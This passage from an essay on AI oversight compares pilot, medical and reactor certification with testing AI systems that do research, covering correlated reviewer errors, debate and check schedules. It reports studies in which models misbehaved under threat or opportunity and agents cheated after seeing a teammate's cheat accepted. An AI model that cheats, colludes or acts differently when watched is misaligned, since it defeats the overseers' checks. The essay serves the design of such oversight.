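Models may be making more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found this trend, although the models it tested are now old. A laboratory should measure the overlap directly by testing possible reviewers on the same planted faults, then choose reviewers that miss different ones.

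Copying a model also allows tests that are impossible with people. A laboratory can restore a model to its earlier state and repeat a test thousands of times with one detail changed, whereas a pilot remembers last year's simulated engine failure. Zhang and colleagues did this on a small scale when they removed the threat, the opportunity or both. With neither present, no model misbehaved in more than 1.3 percent of runs, which is good evidence that those details caused most of the misconduct. A laboratory could likewise vary the signs that people are watching.

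### When supervisors know less than the trainee

Attendings and check pilots usually know more than the people they assess, but a doctoral examiner may know less than the student about the thesis topic. This makes research the closest human case to assessing AI researchers. An attending who couldn't recognize a mistake would give patients little protection, even while watching the operation. Similarly, a laboratory can record an AI system as directly supervised when nobody present can judge its work.

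*Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes judging research by its results from judging it by the process that produced it. Other AI systems can help people evaluate results, but Carlsmith doubts that this help would let typical online gig workers evaluate new work in string theory. The alternative is to study how a system behaves on tasks people can check, and work out whether it would behave the same way on tasks they can't. This again raises the question of the system's motives.

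In one proposed method, debate, two AI systems argue and a person has to judge only a single crucial point. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, but warn that current versions don't solve the problem of combining many uncertain results that share assumptions. They suggest testing such methods on tasks that only specialists can judge. If non-specialists reached the specialists' answers much more often with a method than without it, a laboratory would have some reason to trust the method. This evidence would be weaker for research that no specialist can judge.

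### Where the human schemes disagree

Airlines and reactor plants test people at fixed intervals, while medical boards mostly wait for a complaint. Waiting for complaints would suit AI researchers worst, because there is no patient to report a flawed experiment. Fixed intervals suit people because their skills fade, but a model's weights don't change unless someone changes them. The main trigger for a new test should therefore be a change to the system or its task.

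A laboratory should still run regular checks between changes, but schedule them by the amount of work done instead of by the calendar. A system working at 30 times human speed does a year's worth of human work in about 12 days. The checks should also come at random and look like ordinary tasks.

Medical boards license individuals, while reactor plants grade both individuals and crews. AI researchers need both kinds of grade, but the crew grade matters more, because in Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A laboratory should test the whole team, including the people who review its work, and repeat the test when the mix of models changes. The laboratory still needs individual results to find the source of a failure. If the source is one model's behavior, every copy of that model should stop doing that kind of task.

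The schemes also differ on how much to leave to judgment. Ten Cate and Taylor want committees to weigh a trainee's whole file, while the FDA's plans for medical AI fix the pass marks in advance. Judgment is useful for evidence that scores can't capture, but an AI company's own reviewers have a financial reason to approve a system. The laboratory should therefore require every system to meet fixed pass marks, and still let reviewers refuse one that does.
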